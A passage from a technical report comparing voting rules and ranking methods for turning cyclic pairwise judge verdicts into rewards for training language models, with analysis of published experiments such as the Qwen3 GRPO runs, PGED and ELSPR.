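They also tried both fits on text. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who attached different importance to food, art and romance. They then trained small neural networks on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The standard fit gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward on the original data, but favoured descriptions of art after clones were added. Adding clones hardly changed the weighted fit. The experiment used one prompt and deliberately unbalanced data, and Procaccia and colleagues state that it does not show how common clones are in practice.

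Any such correction needs a measure of similarity, which can hide real differences. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example of three responses that beat one another in a cycle, each winning with two thirds of the votes. If the reward model represents the first and third responses identically, it must give them the same reward. Averaged over that pair, the votes for and against the second response are even, so the cycle disappears. A finer representation separates the pair and reveals the cycle, which no set of scores can fit. In their experiments on joke ratings, sushi preferences and judgments of chatbot answers, the fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail. The reward model therefore partly determines which responses count as clones and which preferences count as cycles.

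### Properties of each method

The next table lists the properties that decide these cases. The top cycle is the top group described under Rank Centrality, and each of its members beats every response outside the group. Each cell includes its supporting source or argument.

| Method | Puts a Condorcet winner first | Ranks the top cycle above the rest | Resists clones | Uses strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
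| Slater | Yes: Aazami and Bray | Yes: Aazami and Bray | No: loop of a, b and c | No: Aazami and Bray |
| Kemeny, with strengths | Yes: Lanctot and colleagues | Yes: Aazami and Bray | No: Lanctot and colleagues | Yes: Aazami and Bray |
| Greedy edge removal | Yes: first step of the procedure | Yes: counting argument below | No: loop of a, b and c | No: Eades, Lin and Smyth |
| Ranked pairs | Yes: Lanctot and colleagues | Yes: Aazami and Bray | Yes: Lanctot and colleagues | Yes: Aazami and Bray |
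| Copeland | Yes: Lanctot and colleagues | Yes: counting argument below | No: Lanctot and colleagues | No: Lanctot and colleagues |
| Borda | No: Maura-Rivero and colleagues | No: colour example | No: Procaccia and colleagues | Yes: Procaccia and colleagues |
| Rank Centrality, bare verdicts | Yes: the walk cannot leave it | Yes: the walk cannot leave it | No: loop of a, b and c | No: its input has none |
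| Rank Centrality, vote shares | No: colour example | No: colour example | No: loop of a, b and c | Yes: Negahban and colleagues |

Aazami and Bray prove the top-cycle result for their whole family by swapping adjacent responses. If an order places a response from outside the top cycle directly above a member of it, swapping the two removes one contradiction between the order and the contest results and affects no other pair, so the original order was not the best.

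Copeland ranks every member of the top cycle above every response outside it. If there are m responses outside the cycle, each member wins at least m contests, and each outsider wins at most m − 1. Greedy edge removal picks the response with the most wins minus losses among those still unplaced, and a similar count shows that it never picks an outsider while members of the top cycle remain.

Lanctot and colleagues list the Schulze method and maximal lotteries as two further methods that choose a Condorcet winner and resist clones. The Schulze method compares chains of wins by their weakest link, while maximal lotteries return probabilities instead of a ranking.

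Borda has a property that Lanctot and colleagues call population consistency, meaning that if two separate sets of voters produce the same winner, combining their votes does not change it. They cite a proof that no deterministic voting method with this property can always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists. Kemeny, Copeland and ranked pairs do always choose one, so a developer using any of them could find that two batches of judges favour the same response but the pooled votes favour another.

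The guarantees in the table also assume that each response can have any score. A reward model calculates scores from features that responses share, so it cannot always produce the voting rule's order. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it with Bradley–Terry or another convex loss can rank one response above another that every voter prefers. Using majority labels does not prevent this, because any rule that chooses such a reward from majority verdicts alone can make the same mistake.

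Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that when the size of the weights is limited, comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features have more influence on the fitted weights. In their smallest example, a single voter cares mostly about one feature, but two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in another. The fit therefore gives most of its weight to the other feature and gets the third comparison wrong. They prove that more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree, can also fail. Under certain assumptions, spreading the comparisons evenly over all directions prevents linear rewards from contradicting a preference that all voters share, but the fit can still contradict a consistent majority order.

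Other fitting procedures avoid both failures. Ge and colleagues construct one that uses Copeland scores and never overrules a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proves that its procedure respects unanimity, Condorcet winners and any consistent majority order. The last guarantee does not apply when majority preferences form a cycle, because no consistent order then exists.

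### How far the methods can disagree

When a group contains no cycle, Slater, Kemeny, greedy edge removal, ranked pairs and Copeland all return the same order. With current judges, more than 90% of groups of four responses contain no cycle. Choosing among these five methods therefore changes the order only in the remaining groups, although it can change the spacing of the rewards in any group. Choosing Borda instead of one of the five can matter in every group where the pipeline has several votes per pair.

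Borda can depart from the majority only to a limited extent. The voting theorist Hannu Nurmi lists two old results showing that Borda never ranks a Condorcet winner last and never ranks a response first if it loses to every other. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in every contest, so its Borda score is above 50%. The mean Borda score of a fully compared group is 50%, so the winner's group-relative advantage is always positive. Borda may therefore reinforce red more than blue, but it still reinforces blue.

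Kemeny and Borda can never give exactly opposite orders, even when there is a cycle. This follows from a theorem that Saari and Merlin (2000) prove in *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule*. They add that the theorem fails for every other method that gives points for places on a ballot.

Dropping the strengths removes this protection, since Klamler's result permits Slater and Kemeny to disagree completely about the best response.

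### Losses that imitate voting rules

Reward models learn by gradient descent, which needs a loss that changes smoothly with the scores. Kemeny and Copeland count things, and counts jump. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose smooth substitutes for both. Let Δ be the first response's score minus the second's, and let y be 1 if the first response won the comparison and −1 if it lost. The losses are

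Soft Kemeny = σ(−yΔ/τ)

Soft Copeland = −y × tanh(β(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)) + (λ/2)Δ²

where σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model and tanh is a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1. When the temperature τ is small, the Soft Kemeny loss is close to 0 if the scores agree with the verdict and close to 1 if they contradict it, so the total approximates the number of contradicted votes. The Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, keeps growing as a mistaken gap widens. In Soft Copeland, β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and the term with λ stops the scores from growing forever.

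The experiments tested these losses on synthetic sets of 5, 7 and 9 alternatives. The votes came from known probabilities with four structures: a clear order, a very sharp order, near-ties and a cycle. The experiments fitted one free score per alternative, rather than a language model or a reward model that reads text.

| Loss | What it recovered |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Missed the Copeland winner in cycles and near-ties, and stayed far from the Kemeny order throughout |
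| Soft Copeland | Found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable, but was erratic in near-ties |
| Soft Kemeny | Came much closer to the Kemeny order than Bradley–Terry did |

In a second experiment, each vote came from one of several hidden contexts with different preferences. Bradley–Terry often missed the Condorcet winner. Soft Kemeny always chose it, and Soft Copeland chose it when the majorities were stable. An and colleagues attribute the instability to the Copeland rule itself, which is sensitive to near-ties.

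An and colleagues report that Bradley–Terry stayed far from the Kemeny order even when the data had a clear order and the vote probabilities followed from it. This is puzzling, because the Borda and Kemeny orders are the same in that case and Bradley–Terry should find them. Sampling noise or incomplete optimisation would explain the result better than a difference between voting rules.

The Soft Copeland loss also appears to approximate a rule other than Copeland. The Soft Kemeny loss equals ½ − y(σ(Δ/τ) − ½), which, apart from a constant, is the first term of the Soft Copeland loss without the tanh. Averaged over many votes, y becomes the vote margin in both losses, so both give a lopsided contest more weight than a close one, whereas the Copeland rule weights them equally.

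With a very small λ, minimising Soft Copeland amounts to minimising the contradicted margins, which is Kemeny ranking. With a very large λ, all the score gaps are small, so the tanh curve is almost a straight line and the fit becomes HodgeRank on vote margins, which gives the Borda order. For the four responses, both extremes put C first, but true Copeland puts it joint last. The paper's theorem on the Copeland limit does not show that Soft Copeland gives the Copeland order, because it counts each alternative's wins by the fitted scores rather than by the votes. A developer who wants Copeland can get it more simply by reducing the votes to majority labels before an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

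### Length, style, caution and political slant

No published study appears to have measured whether one of these methods favours longer, more cautious, more polished or more politically slanted responses than another. The nearest evidence is the experiment with descriptions of Paris. After the researchers added clones, the standard fit began to score art above romance, but the weighted fit did not. The method caused this difference in content, but the experiment used only one prompt and simulated annotators.

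The following is conjecture. A hedged answer that few people love and nobody hates resembles red in the colour example, so Borda might favour caution more than Kemeny or Copeland would. If judges split 60 to 40 on a political question, the majority methods might favour the larger camp's preferred answer, while Borda might favour a balanced one if both camps rank it above most of the other answers.

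The preference for longer answers may depend less on the method. A judge that always prefers the longer answer produces no cycles, so every method would rank the responses from longest to shortest. The methods could differ if the judge prefers length only in some comparisons, or if a reward model gives length extra influence because responses vary so much in length, as Hollender and Kraiczy's example would suggest.

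A developer could test these guesses without training a model. They could apply each method to the same stored votes from a few thousand groups, then compare the length, amount of hedging and political slant of the responses each method ranks first.

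## What changed when language models were trained with different methods?

In published training runs, benchmark scores differed only slightly between methods of resolving cycles. One experiment compared several methods on the same model with the same judge, and the leading methods scored so closely that chance could explain their order. None of the runs was designed to measure how the method changes a model's values.

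### From verdicts to advantages

A ranking affects training only through the group-relative advantages, which are positive only for responses with above-average rewards. According to *GRRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for machine translation, ranking any two responses in the wrong order therefore misleads training. The size of the effect depends on where the two rewards fall relative to the average. If both are above average, training still reinforces both responses, but in the wrong proportion.

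Here are the advantages of the four responses from the earlier sections, using bare verdicts.

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins minus losses, all six verdicts | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Wins minus losses, without C's win over A | +1.26 | +0.63 | −1.26 | −0.63 |
| Places in the order A, B, D, C | +1.34 | +0.45 | −1.34 | −0.45 |
| Rank Centrality | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

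Deleting C's win over A changes how strongly training pushes on all four responses. A's net wins rise from 1 to 2, and C's fall from −1 to −2. B and D keep the same net wins, but their advantages shrink in magnitude from 1 to 0.63 because the group's standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.58.

The third row uses evenly spaced rewards, as in *RankBuffer* (2026), which ranks the whole group and gives the worst response −1, the best +1 and the others values at equal steps in between. This has the same effect as reversing C's win over A instead of deleting it, because A then has three wins, B two, D one and C none. A developer who trains on ranks from a Kemeny or Slater order therefore treats each overruled verdict as if the judge had given the opposite one.

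Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. A HodgeRank score is the net wins divided by the size of the group, so win rate, wins minus losses and HodgeRank train the model identically when no pair is tied. Some programs, including *RankBuffer*'s, divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute the standard deviation of G rewards. This makes every advantage 13% smaller in a group of four and 6% smaller in a group of eight, with every ranking method.

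Edge removal can also create a training signal where counting gives none. When there are only three responses and they form a cycle, counting gives each an advantage of zero. Removing one edge gives them advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, and an arbitrary tie-break decides which response gets which. If the tie-break is unrelated to quality, these advantages average out to zero over many prompts, but they still add noise to training.

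### Methods differ even without a cycle

Suppose the judge ranks four responses consistently in the order A, B, C, D. Every method that uses only the verdicts picks the same best response, but the advantages still differ between methods.

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, HodgeRank or edge removal | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Rank Centrality with one imaginary vote per side | +1.54 | +0.17 | −0.61 | −1.10 |
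| Rank Centrality without imaginary votes | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Counting wins spaces the responses' scores evenly. Rank Centrality gives the top response a disproportionately high score because its random walk keeps returning to that response. Without imaginary votes, the walk never leaves the top response, and training then lowers B's probability exactly as it lowers D's, even though B beat two of the other three responses.

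Most groups of four contain no cycle, so these differences in spacing could affect training more than the treatment of cycles does. *GOPO* (2026) provides some evidence that spacing matters. It trains on the ranks of a reward model's scores instead of the scores themselves. In a test with Qwen3-4B on chat prompts, it achieved a consistently higher average reward than ordinary training, on both the training prompts and a separate validation set. Both methods used the same reward model, so the order of the responses in any given group would have been the same. Success was also measured by that reward model's score, so the result does not establish that people would prefer GOPO's answers.

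Dividing by the standard deviation makes small gaps matter more. *ArenaRL*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes how this magnifies noise when a judge scores each response separately and the responses become more alike during training. The scores fall within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9, so their standard deviation is small, and the judge's random variation is about as large as the real differences. Ranking the responses gives the rewards a fixed spacing, but it can't make a near-random verdict reliable, and two almost equal responses still end up a full step apart.

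### Seven rewards for the same model

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the first version of the main experiment in *Taming the Judge*, a paper they later revised and retitled *Voting with the Graph*. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, using GRPO, the algorithm that introduced the group-relative advantage. The prompts were 1,000 Chinese and English queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, the model wrote a group of responses, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared every pair.

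The revision compares seven ways of turning the verdicts into rewards, with five random seeds for each. The scores come from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 judges answers to difficult requests.

| Reward | Overall Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Greedy edge removal | 52.9 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 |
| Win rate | 51.6 |
| Random edge removal | 51.6 |
| Plackett–Luce | 51.5 |
| Random edge reversal | 51.0 |
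| Rank Centrality | 49.9 |

The win rate method is Copeland scoring. Plackett–Luce is the Bradley–Terry model when applied to pairs, and here it is fitted to each group separately. Random removal finds a preference cycle, deletes one of its preferences at random, and repeats until no cycles are left. Random reversal does the same but reverses the preference instead of deleting it.

Liu and colleagues attribute reversal's low score to the harm done by reversing a correct verdict. The fair test of that claim is to compare reversal with random removal, since both choose the arrow at random. Their scores differ by 0.6 points. None of the seven methods reverses the arrows that greedy removal deletes, so the experiment does not test the common practice of carefully computing an order and then training on the positions in it.

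The first version of the experiment included separate scores for code, mathematics and writing. It used exact minimum removal instead of the greedy procedure.

| Reward, first version | Code | Mathematics | Writing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.6 | 45.2 | 55.0 | 49.0 |
| Win rate | 49.8 | 46.4 | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Random edge removal | 49.8 | 46.6 | 58.4 | 51.6 |
| Random edge reversal | 50.9 | 45.1 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
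| Minimum edge removal | 52.8 | 47.2 | 58.2 | 52.7 |

Minimum removal's lead over win rate came mainly from code, where it was 3.0 points ahead. It led by 0.8 in both mathematics and writing. Random removal had the best writing score. In the revision, Rank Centrality scored highest of the seven methods in mathematics (50.0) and lowest in writing (49.8). The overall score is roughly the average of the three, so Rank Centrality's code score must also have been about 50.

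### Could the lead be chance?

Greedy removal's 0.4-point lead over HodgeRank is well within the variation between seeds, and its 1.3-point lead over win rate is borderline. With five seeds per method, the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 0.63 times the standard deviation between seeds. So a 1.3-point lead reaches two standard errors only if that standard deviation is about one point or less.

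HodgeRank and win rate give identical advantages in any group without ties, yet their scores differ by 0.9 points. Ties could explain some of the gap, depending on how the program counts them. Suppose A beats everyone, D loses to everyone, and B ties with C. HodgeRank then gives the advantages +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Win rate gives the same values if a tie counts as half a win, but +1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15 if it counts as nothing. Even then, the difference is modest and affects only groups that contain a tie. Since the two rewards are so similar, the gap in their scores suggests that chance alone can produce differences of about 0.9 points. If we treat the two as one method and average their scores, greedy removal's lead shrinks to about 0.85 points.

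Greedy removal and HodgeRank are even closer, because both use wins minus losses. They give identical advantages in every group without a loop, with or without ties, so any real benefit of greedy removal over HodgeRank has to come from the minority of prompts with a loop. This judge produced loops in about 7% of the four-response benchmark samples discussed earlier. At that rate, the two methods would differ on about 70 of the 1,000 prompts in each pass through the data. The share in training may well be higher, because responses from a single model tend to be close in quality and larger groups contain more loops.

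The best evidence for a real effect is its consistency. In the first version, minimum removal beat the win-rate method on Arena-Hard with all five judging prompts, all three judge models, and groups of four, five, six and seven responses. Its lead averaged 1.3 points across the three judges and was largest, at 2.3 points, with the weaker Qwen3-14B as judge. A method with no advantage would be unlikely to win so many comparisons, although some of them share training runs and so are weaker evidence than separate tests.

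The lead did not clearly grow with the number of cycles, however.

| Judging prompt | Samples with a loop | Win rate | Minimum removal | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five weighted criteria | 6.7% | 51.0 | 51.6 | 0.6 |
| Four qualities in one sentence | 6.3% | 51.2 | 52.7 | 1.5 |
| Four criteria, find a winner | 5.7% | 50.0 | 51.1 | 1.1 |
| Four criteria, tie if in doubt | 2.3% | 51.4 | 52.0 | 0.6 |

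The prompt that produced the most loops had the same lead as one that produced a third as many, whereas we would expect it to have the largest lead if removing loops caused the gain. Four prompts are too few to rule out a relationship, but they do little to support one. Win rate had its highest score and minimum removal its second highest with the cautious prompt, even though that prompt had the lowest benchmark accuracy of the four. Neither the judge's accuracy nor its cycle rate predicted how well the trained model would do.

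Other benchmarks in the first version gave mixed results. With Qwen3-14B, minimum removal scored higher than win rate on both turns of MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, and was nearly tied with it on WritingBench (8.416 to 8.402). Liu and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen3-8B with GSPO, a related optimiser. For that model, minimum removal scored higher on Arena-Hard (52.3 to 51.8) and the first turn of MT-Bench (7.45 to 6.76), while win rate scored higher on WritingBench (8.373 to 8.322) and very slightly higher on the second turn of MT-Bench.

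### What happened with Rank Centrality?

Rank Centrality's low score, which looks like the clearest evidence that the choice of method matters, may not reflect standard Rank Centrality. The pseudocode that Liu and colleagues print differs from the standard method because it sets a matrix entry to 1 when response i beats response j, then uses that entry to move the random walk from i to j. The walk therefore goes from winners to losers, and the responses that lose most get the highest rewards.

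The pseudocode also uses the row-normalised walk, which tends to favour responses with more losses even when it runs in the right direction. Adding a very small number to each entry lets the walk continue from a response with no arrows to follow. These are the results for four responses in the clear order A, B, C, D.

| Direction of the walk | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner to loser, as printed | −0.93 | −0.64 | −0.07 | +1.65 |
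| Loser to winner | +1.65 | −0.07 | −0.64 | −0.93 |

As printed, the pseudocode strongly reinforces the worst response and makes the best one less likely. The program that produced the results may have used the correct direction.

The scores are mixed evidence on whether the reward was reversed. Rank Centrality's writing score of 49.8 is about five points below the untrained model's score in the first version, as we might expect if training rewarded the wrong responses. But its mathematics and code scores are about five and three points above the untrained model's, and a reversed reward should have lowered those too. A correct implementation could also change the balance between subjects, because the method concentrates the reward on the top response. Until someone repeats the run with a verified implementation, the result is weak evidence against spectral ranking.

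The pseudocode for Plackett–Luce also leaves out a step. It estimates a strength for each response and uses the logarithm of that strength as the reward. A response with no wins gets a strength of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Every group without a loop or a tie contains such a response, so the program must have applied a minimum value or some other correction. The correction could affect all the advantages in the group. If the minimum is tiny, the winless response's reward falls so far below the rest that the others end up with similar advantages.

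### How the two versions compare

The two versions of the experiment differ in more than the number of seeds. In *Taming the Judge*, each score is the highest that any training step reached in two runs. Choosing the best step by its benchmark score inflates every method's result, especially where scores fluctuate most. The revision's five-seed design is better evidence.

The removal method also changed between versions. For groups of up to ten responses, the first version searches all possibilities and so deletes the fewest arrows possible. The revision uses the greedy procedure, which sometimes deletes more. If all 40 cyclic tournaments of four responses were equally common and a coin flip settled each tie, the greedy procedure would find the minimum in 70% of them. The overall score still rose slightly, from 52.7 to 52.9. These runs give no sign that exact removal trains a better model,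 but no experiment compares the two methods under the same conditions.

Random removal scored 51.6 and random reversal 51.0 in both versions, although one version describes the peak of two runs and the other describes five seeds. If new runs typically changed a score by half a point, both scores would match to the decimal less than 1% of the time. The revision may have kept the earlier figures for these two methods, in which case its table mixes two kinds of measurement.

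In the first version, minimum removal has identical code, mathematics, writing and overall scores in the main results and in the comparison of removal methods, even though the text describes a different judging prompt for each. The win-rate scores differ, but both tables may still include the same set of minimum-removal runs, which would make one of the five prompt comparisons less independent than it looks. The revision gives two different scores for training with its main prompt.

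The paper's two versions also conflict on the test with three judges, which trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO according to the first version but Qwen3-8B with GSPO according to the revision. None of these discrepancies shows that greedy removal fails to help, but they make it harder to rely on a difference of about one point.

### Comparing responses matters more than breaking cycles

The same experiments show a larger difference between comparing responses and scoring them one at a time. In the first version, the judge also rated each response separately on a scale of 1 to 10. Training on these ratings gave an Arena-Hard score of 48.5, slightly below the untrained model's 49.0. Training on win rates gave 51.4, which is 2.9 points more than training on separate ratings, and minimum removal added another 1.3.

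*RankBuffer* reports a similar result from training Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on 1,000 prompts, with eight responses to each. Its method keeps a ranked list of earlier responses to each prompt, places each new response on that list, and uses the judge to rank only the new responses that fall in the same gap. The trained model averaged 57.3 across four benchmarks, 3.8 points above the best result from methods that rate responses separately.

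The experiment also tested several rewards based on comparisons, including an exhaustive round-robin ranked by win rate and the knockout tournament from *ArenaRL*. The best of these, RRC-SCR, derives its rewards from pairwise wins. It performed almost the same as *RankBuffer* but used more than twice as many judge tokens. None of the methods tested explicitly removes cycles.

In *RankBuffer*, freezing the ranked list after the first pass through the prompts lowered the average score by 2.3 points when the list started with answers from an existing dataset, but raised it by 1.2 points when the list started with the model's own answers. The reversal may have a real cause, but differences of one or two points between single configurations are hard to interpret. The same Qwen3 model also supplied the training rewards and judged all four benchmarks, so the scores partly measure how well training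 optimized for that judge.

### Choosing fine-tuning data with a cycle-free graph

Removing cycles can also change which answers a model learns to imitate. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed a method for removing cycles called Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising (PGED). They published the final version in 2026 as *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*.

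PGED works in three steps:

1. Several judges compare every pair of responses, and the method adds up their votes to give each arrow a weight.
2. A weighted version of the greedy procedure puts the responses in order and deletes the arrows that contradict it.
3. The method ranks each response by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows, and breaks ties alphabetically.

In the fine-tuning test, Hu and colleagues had Qwen1.5-14B write eight answers to each of 5,000 instructions. Three small models, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, judged the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on only the top-ranked answer to each instruction, so the rest of the ranking did not affect training. With the four responses in the running example, bare verdicts would usually lead the model to imitate A or B, while vote strengths could lead it to imitate C.

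A separate reward model scored the results on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that test helpfulness and harmlessness. The scores are averages of three runs over four parts of the dataset.

| How the answer was chosen | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 64.9 | 62.6 |
| At random | 66.6 | 61.1 |
| Longest answer | 66.6 | 62.3 |
| ContraSolver | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| PGED | 68.7 | 66.6 |

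PGED scored at least two points higher than every alternative with Llama and at least four points higher with Mistral. But no model was fine-tuned on answers that the same three judges chose without cycle removal, so the gain could come from having three judges, from comparing the answers at all, or from removing the cycles.

ContraSolver's results give reason to doubt the last explanation. The method also looks for contradictory verdicts in a preference graph, using one large judge, Qwen2-72B. Llama did no better when trained on its choices than on random ones, and Mistral did only about one point better. Removing contradictions alone was evidently not enough to produce a gain like PGED's.

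Hu and colleagues did compare results with and without cycle removal in a different test, which involved no training. The judges picked the best of ten existing answers. Across five benchmarks, the three judges averaged 54.9 without removal and 57.0 with it. An appendix reports 56.1 for what appears to be the same setup with removal, so the gain may be closer to one point.

The ranking rule may also have put the version without removal at a disadvantage. If a rule ranks responses by how many others they can reach, all the responses in a loop tie, because each can reach the rest. In the running example, A, B, C and D would tie, and alphabetical order would decide the winner. If the version without removal used this rule, the test compared cycle removal with a nearly arbitrary choice among the responses in the top loop. Counting each response's wins would have been a stronger alternative.

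The results for a single judge, Qwen2-72B, allow a fairer comparison because they include the Bradley–Terry model, which ranks by number of wins when every pair has been compared equally often.

| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry | Cycle removal |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 62.8 | 68.9 |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 32.9 | 31.2 |
| MATH | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 86.6 | 87.5 |
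| GAIA (assistant tasks) | 12.1 | 12.3 |
| Average | 53.9 | 55.0 |

Cycle removal's higher average comes entirely from HumanEval, where its lead of six percentage points amounts to about ten of the 164 problems. Both methods average 51.6 over the other four benchmarks. Bradley–Terry scores higher on AlpacaEval, the only one of the five that relies on preferences between open-ended answers. The programming problems have correct answers, so cycle removal may well have corrected some of the judge's errors on them. That would not show how cycle removal affects answers that people value for different reasons.

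### Benchmark scores do not measure values

An Arena-Hard score measures how well a model's answers satisfy a judge. Two models could get the same score even if one gives blunt advice and the other hedges, or if they favour different sides of a political question. The size of the difference in overall scores therefore does not establish whether the methods teach similar values.

The model trained with Rank Centrality scored only 1.7 points below the win-rate model overall, but its balance between mathematics and writing was quite different from that of the models in the first version. This suggests that models with similar overall scores can have quite different strengths. Even if the method was implemented correctly, the difference would be one of ability, and it would still be unclear whether the model had become more cautious, more agreeable or more partisan.

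HH-RLHF comes closer to measuring values because it separates harmlessness from helpfulness. Compared with fine-tuning Llama on random answers, PGED raised the harmlessness score by 2.4 points and the three helpfulness scores by 1.8 to 2.4 points, so it did not noticeably favour one over the other. But without a model trained on the same judges' win counts, we can't tell whether removing cycles in particular changes the balance. Hu and colleagues warn that combining judges and removing inconsistencies may suppress minority preferences, a risk that none of their benchmarks tests.

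Researchers could run a more direct test on the models that Liu and colleagues trained. They could give every model the same requests for advice, disputed political questions and borderline requests, then compare how long the answers are, how often they hedge or refuse, and which positions they favour. The five seeds for each method would show how much models differ by chance, and a difference between methods would have to exceed that.

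## Can training avoid breaking the cycle?

Every method compared so far contradicts or weakens some of the verdicts in a loop. A developer can try to avoid this by removing the contradictory comparisons before training, treating the responses in a loop as tied, or keeping the loop and training the model to vary its answers. The evidence is uneven, since researchers have tested filtering on judges, tied winners on synthetic tournaments and recorded votes, and varied answers on language models.

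### Discarding the comparisons that cause loops

Yu and colleagues built ELSPR to filter the data that trains a judge. For each question, it draws the tournament and finds the strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of responses in which a chain of wins leads from any member to any other. Every loop lies inside a single component, so the comparisons that cause trouble are all between members of the same component.

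In the running example, one loop includes all four responses, so the whole tournament is one component. A filter that removed everything inside a component would leave no data for this prompt. ELSPR is more selective. Most responses in the tests were in a component, but it discarded only about a fifth of the comparisons.

To test the filter, Yu and colleagues had the large model Qwen2.5-Max judge the comparisons and trained the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate its verdicts. The table gives averages over five test sets.

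| Training data for the small judge | Responses caught in a loop |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| All comparisons | 60% |
| A random 80% of them | 60% |
| The 80% that ELSPR kept | 47% |

The random filter made no difference, so the improvement comes from which comparisons ELSPR removes, not how many. The improvement also carried over to new questions. Across all five test sets, including those unlike each judge's training data, filtering lowered the average rate from 64.3% to 50.5%.

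However, the judge's accuracy, measured by agreement with human majorities, rose only from 66.5% to 67.1% on average, and it did not rise on one of the five datasets. If the discarded comparisons had mostly been mistakes that misled the judge, we would expect a larger gain.

### Error or contested question?

The human check described earlier found that annotators agreed on 34.4% of the discarded comparisons and 52.6% of the kept ones. The judge's verdicts matched human choices 51.2% of the time on the discarded data and 80.6% of the time on the kept data. Yu and colleagues conclude that the discarded data are of low quality.

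A match rate of 51.2% could mean that the judge was guessing or that the people were evenly split. No verdict can agree with more than half of an evenly split group, so the low match rate does not prove that the judge was wrong.

The 34.4% agreement figure must come from a stricter measure than how often two annotators pick the same side. If each independently picks a given side with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 50%. If three annotators had to agree, random answers would all match 25% of the time. If two annotators could also declare a tie, random answers would match 33% of the time, and the discarded comparisons would be almost indistinguishable from noise.

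Even then, a 50/50 split could mean that annotators are indifferent or that they hold firm, opposing views. Asking the same annotators again a week later would help distinguish the two, because people with firm views are more likely to repeat their answers.

During the model's training, the judge has to compare museum itineraries with beach itineraries even if the filter removed such pairs from the judge's own training data. In that case, it applies whatever it learned from the easier comparisons, perhaps that the more detailed answer wins, and it may do so very consistently. The model then learns a definite preference on a question where people disagreed, without using anyone's opinion on that question.

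Filtering also removes much of the judge's practice on close comparisons, which are the ones it will meet most often in training.

### Returning a set of winners

Another option is to accept that a loop has no single winner and return several winners. The simplest set of winners is the top cycle, from the earlier table of properties. Here it contains all four responses, so they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

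The uncovered set is more selective. One response covers another if it beats that response and everything that response beats. In the example, B covers D because B beats both D and C, the only response D beats. No other response is covered, so the uncovered set is A, B and C. A reward of 1 for members and 0 for D gives A, B and C an advantage of +0.58 each and D an advantage of −1.73.

That is a large penalty to base on B's 55% win over D. If B's share fell to 49%, D would cover B, and B would receive the −1.73 instead.

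*Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (Alqithami, 2026) smooths out such jumps. (Here, "equilibrium" means a winning set, not the solution of a game.) The method turns each vote share p into an arrow strength σ((p − ½)/τ), where a smaller τ brings the result closer to a simple win or loss. It then uses smooth versions of the maximum and minimum to measure how strongly each response covers every other, and gives each response a score between 0 and 1. With the smoothing constants set to 0.035, a value Alqithami uses, the scores are 0.99 for A, 0.98 for C, 0.85 for B and 0.25 for D. B now ranks below A and C because its place in the set is less secure.

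Smoothing can also produce errors. Alqithami constructs a case in which response a beats responses b and c with 50.1% of the votes, and b beats c with 90%. The correct set contains only a, but smoothing scores b higher than a. When every contest is a tie, every response scores 0.625, so a score above 0.5 need not reflect any evidence.

In the experiments, networks learned to predict the winning set from incomplete comparisons. On synthetic tournaments with 24 alternatives, training through the uncovered set raised F1, a measure of overlap with the correct set that runs from 0 to 1, from about 0.63 to 0.67. The networks still found exactly the right set only 1.16% of the time, and the smooth version showed no advantage in a separate test with equal compute. On 36 sets of recorded human votes, a simple method based on counts scored 0.874, slightly ahead of the best learned alternative at 0.870.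 In 33 of the 36, the correct set was either a single winner or all the alternatives, so a more refined method had little room to improve on the simple one.

Finding a winning set also requires nearly complete data. Suppose a judge has found only that a beats b and b beats c. The winning set is a alone if a beats c, but all three if c beats a. Pipelines that compare each response only with its neighbours in a ring leave many pairs uncompared.

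Training on tied winners does not teach a model which of them to prefer, so its earlier tendencies largely determine which it favors. If it already wrote mostly museum itineraries, it will probably continue to.

### A lottery that no answer beats

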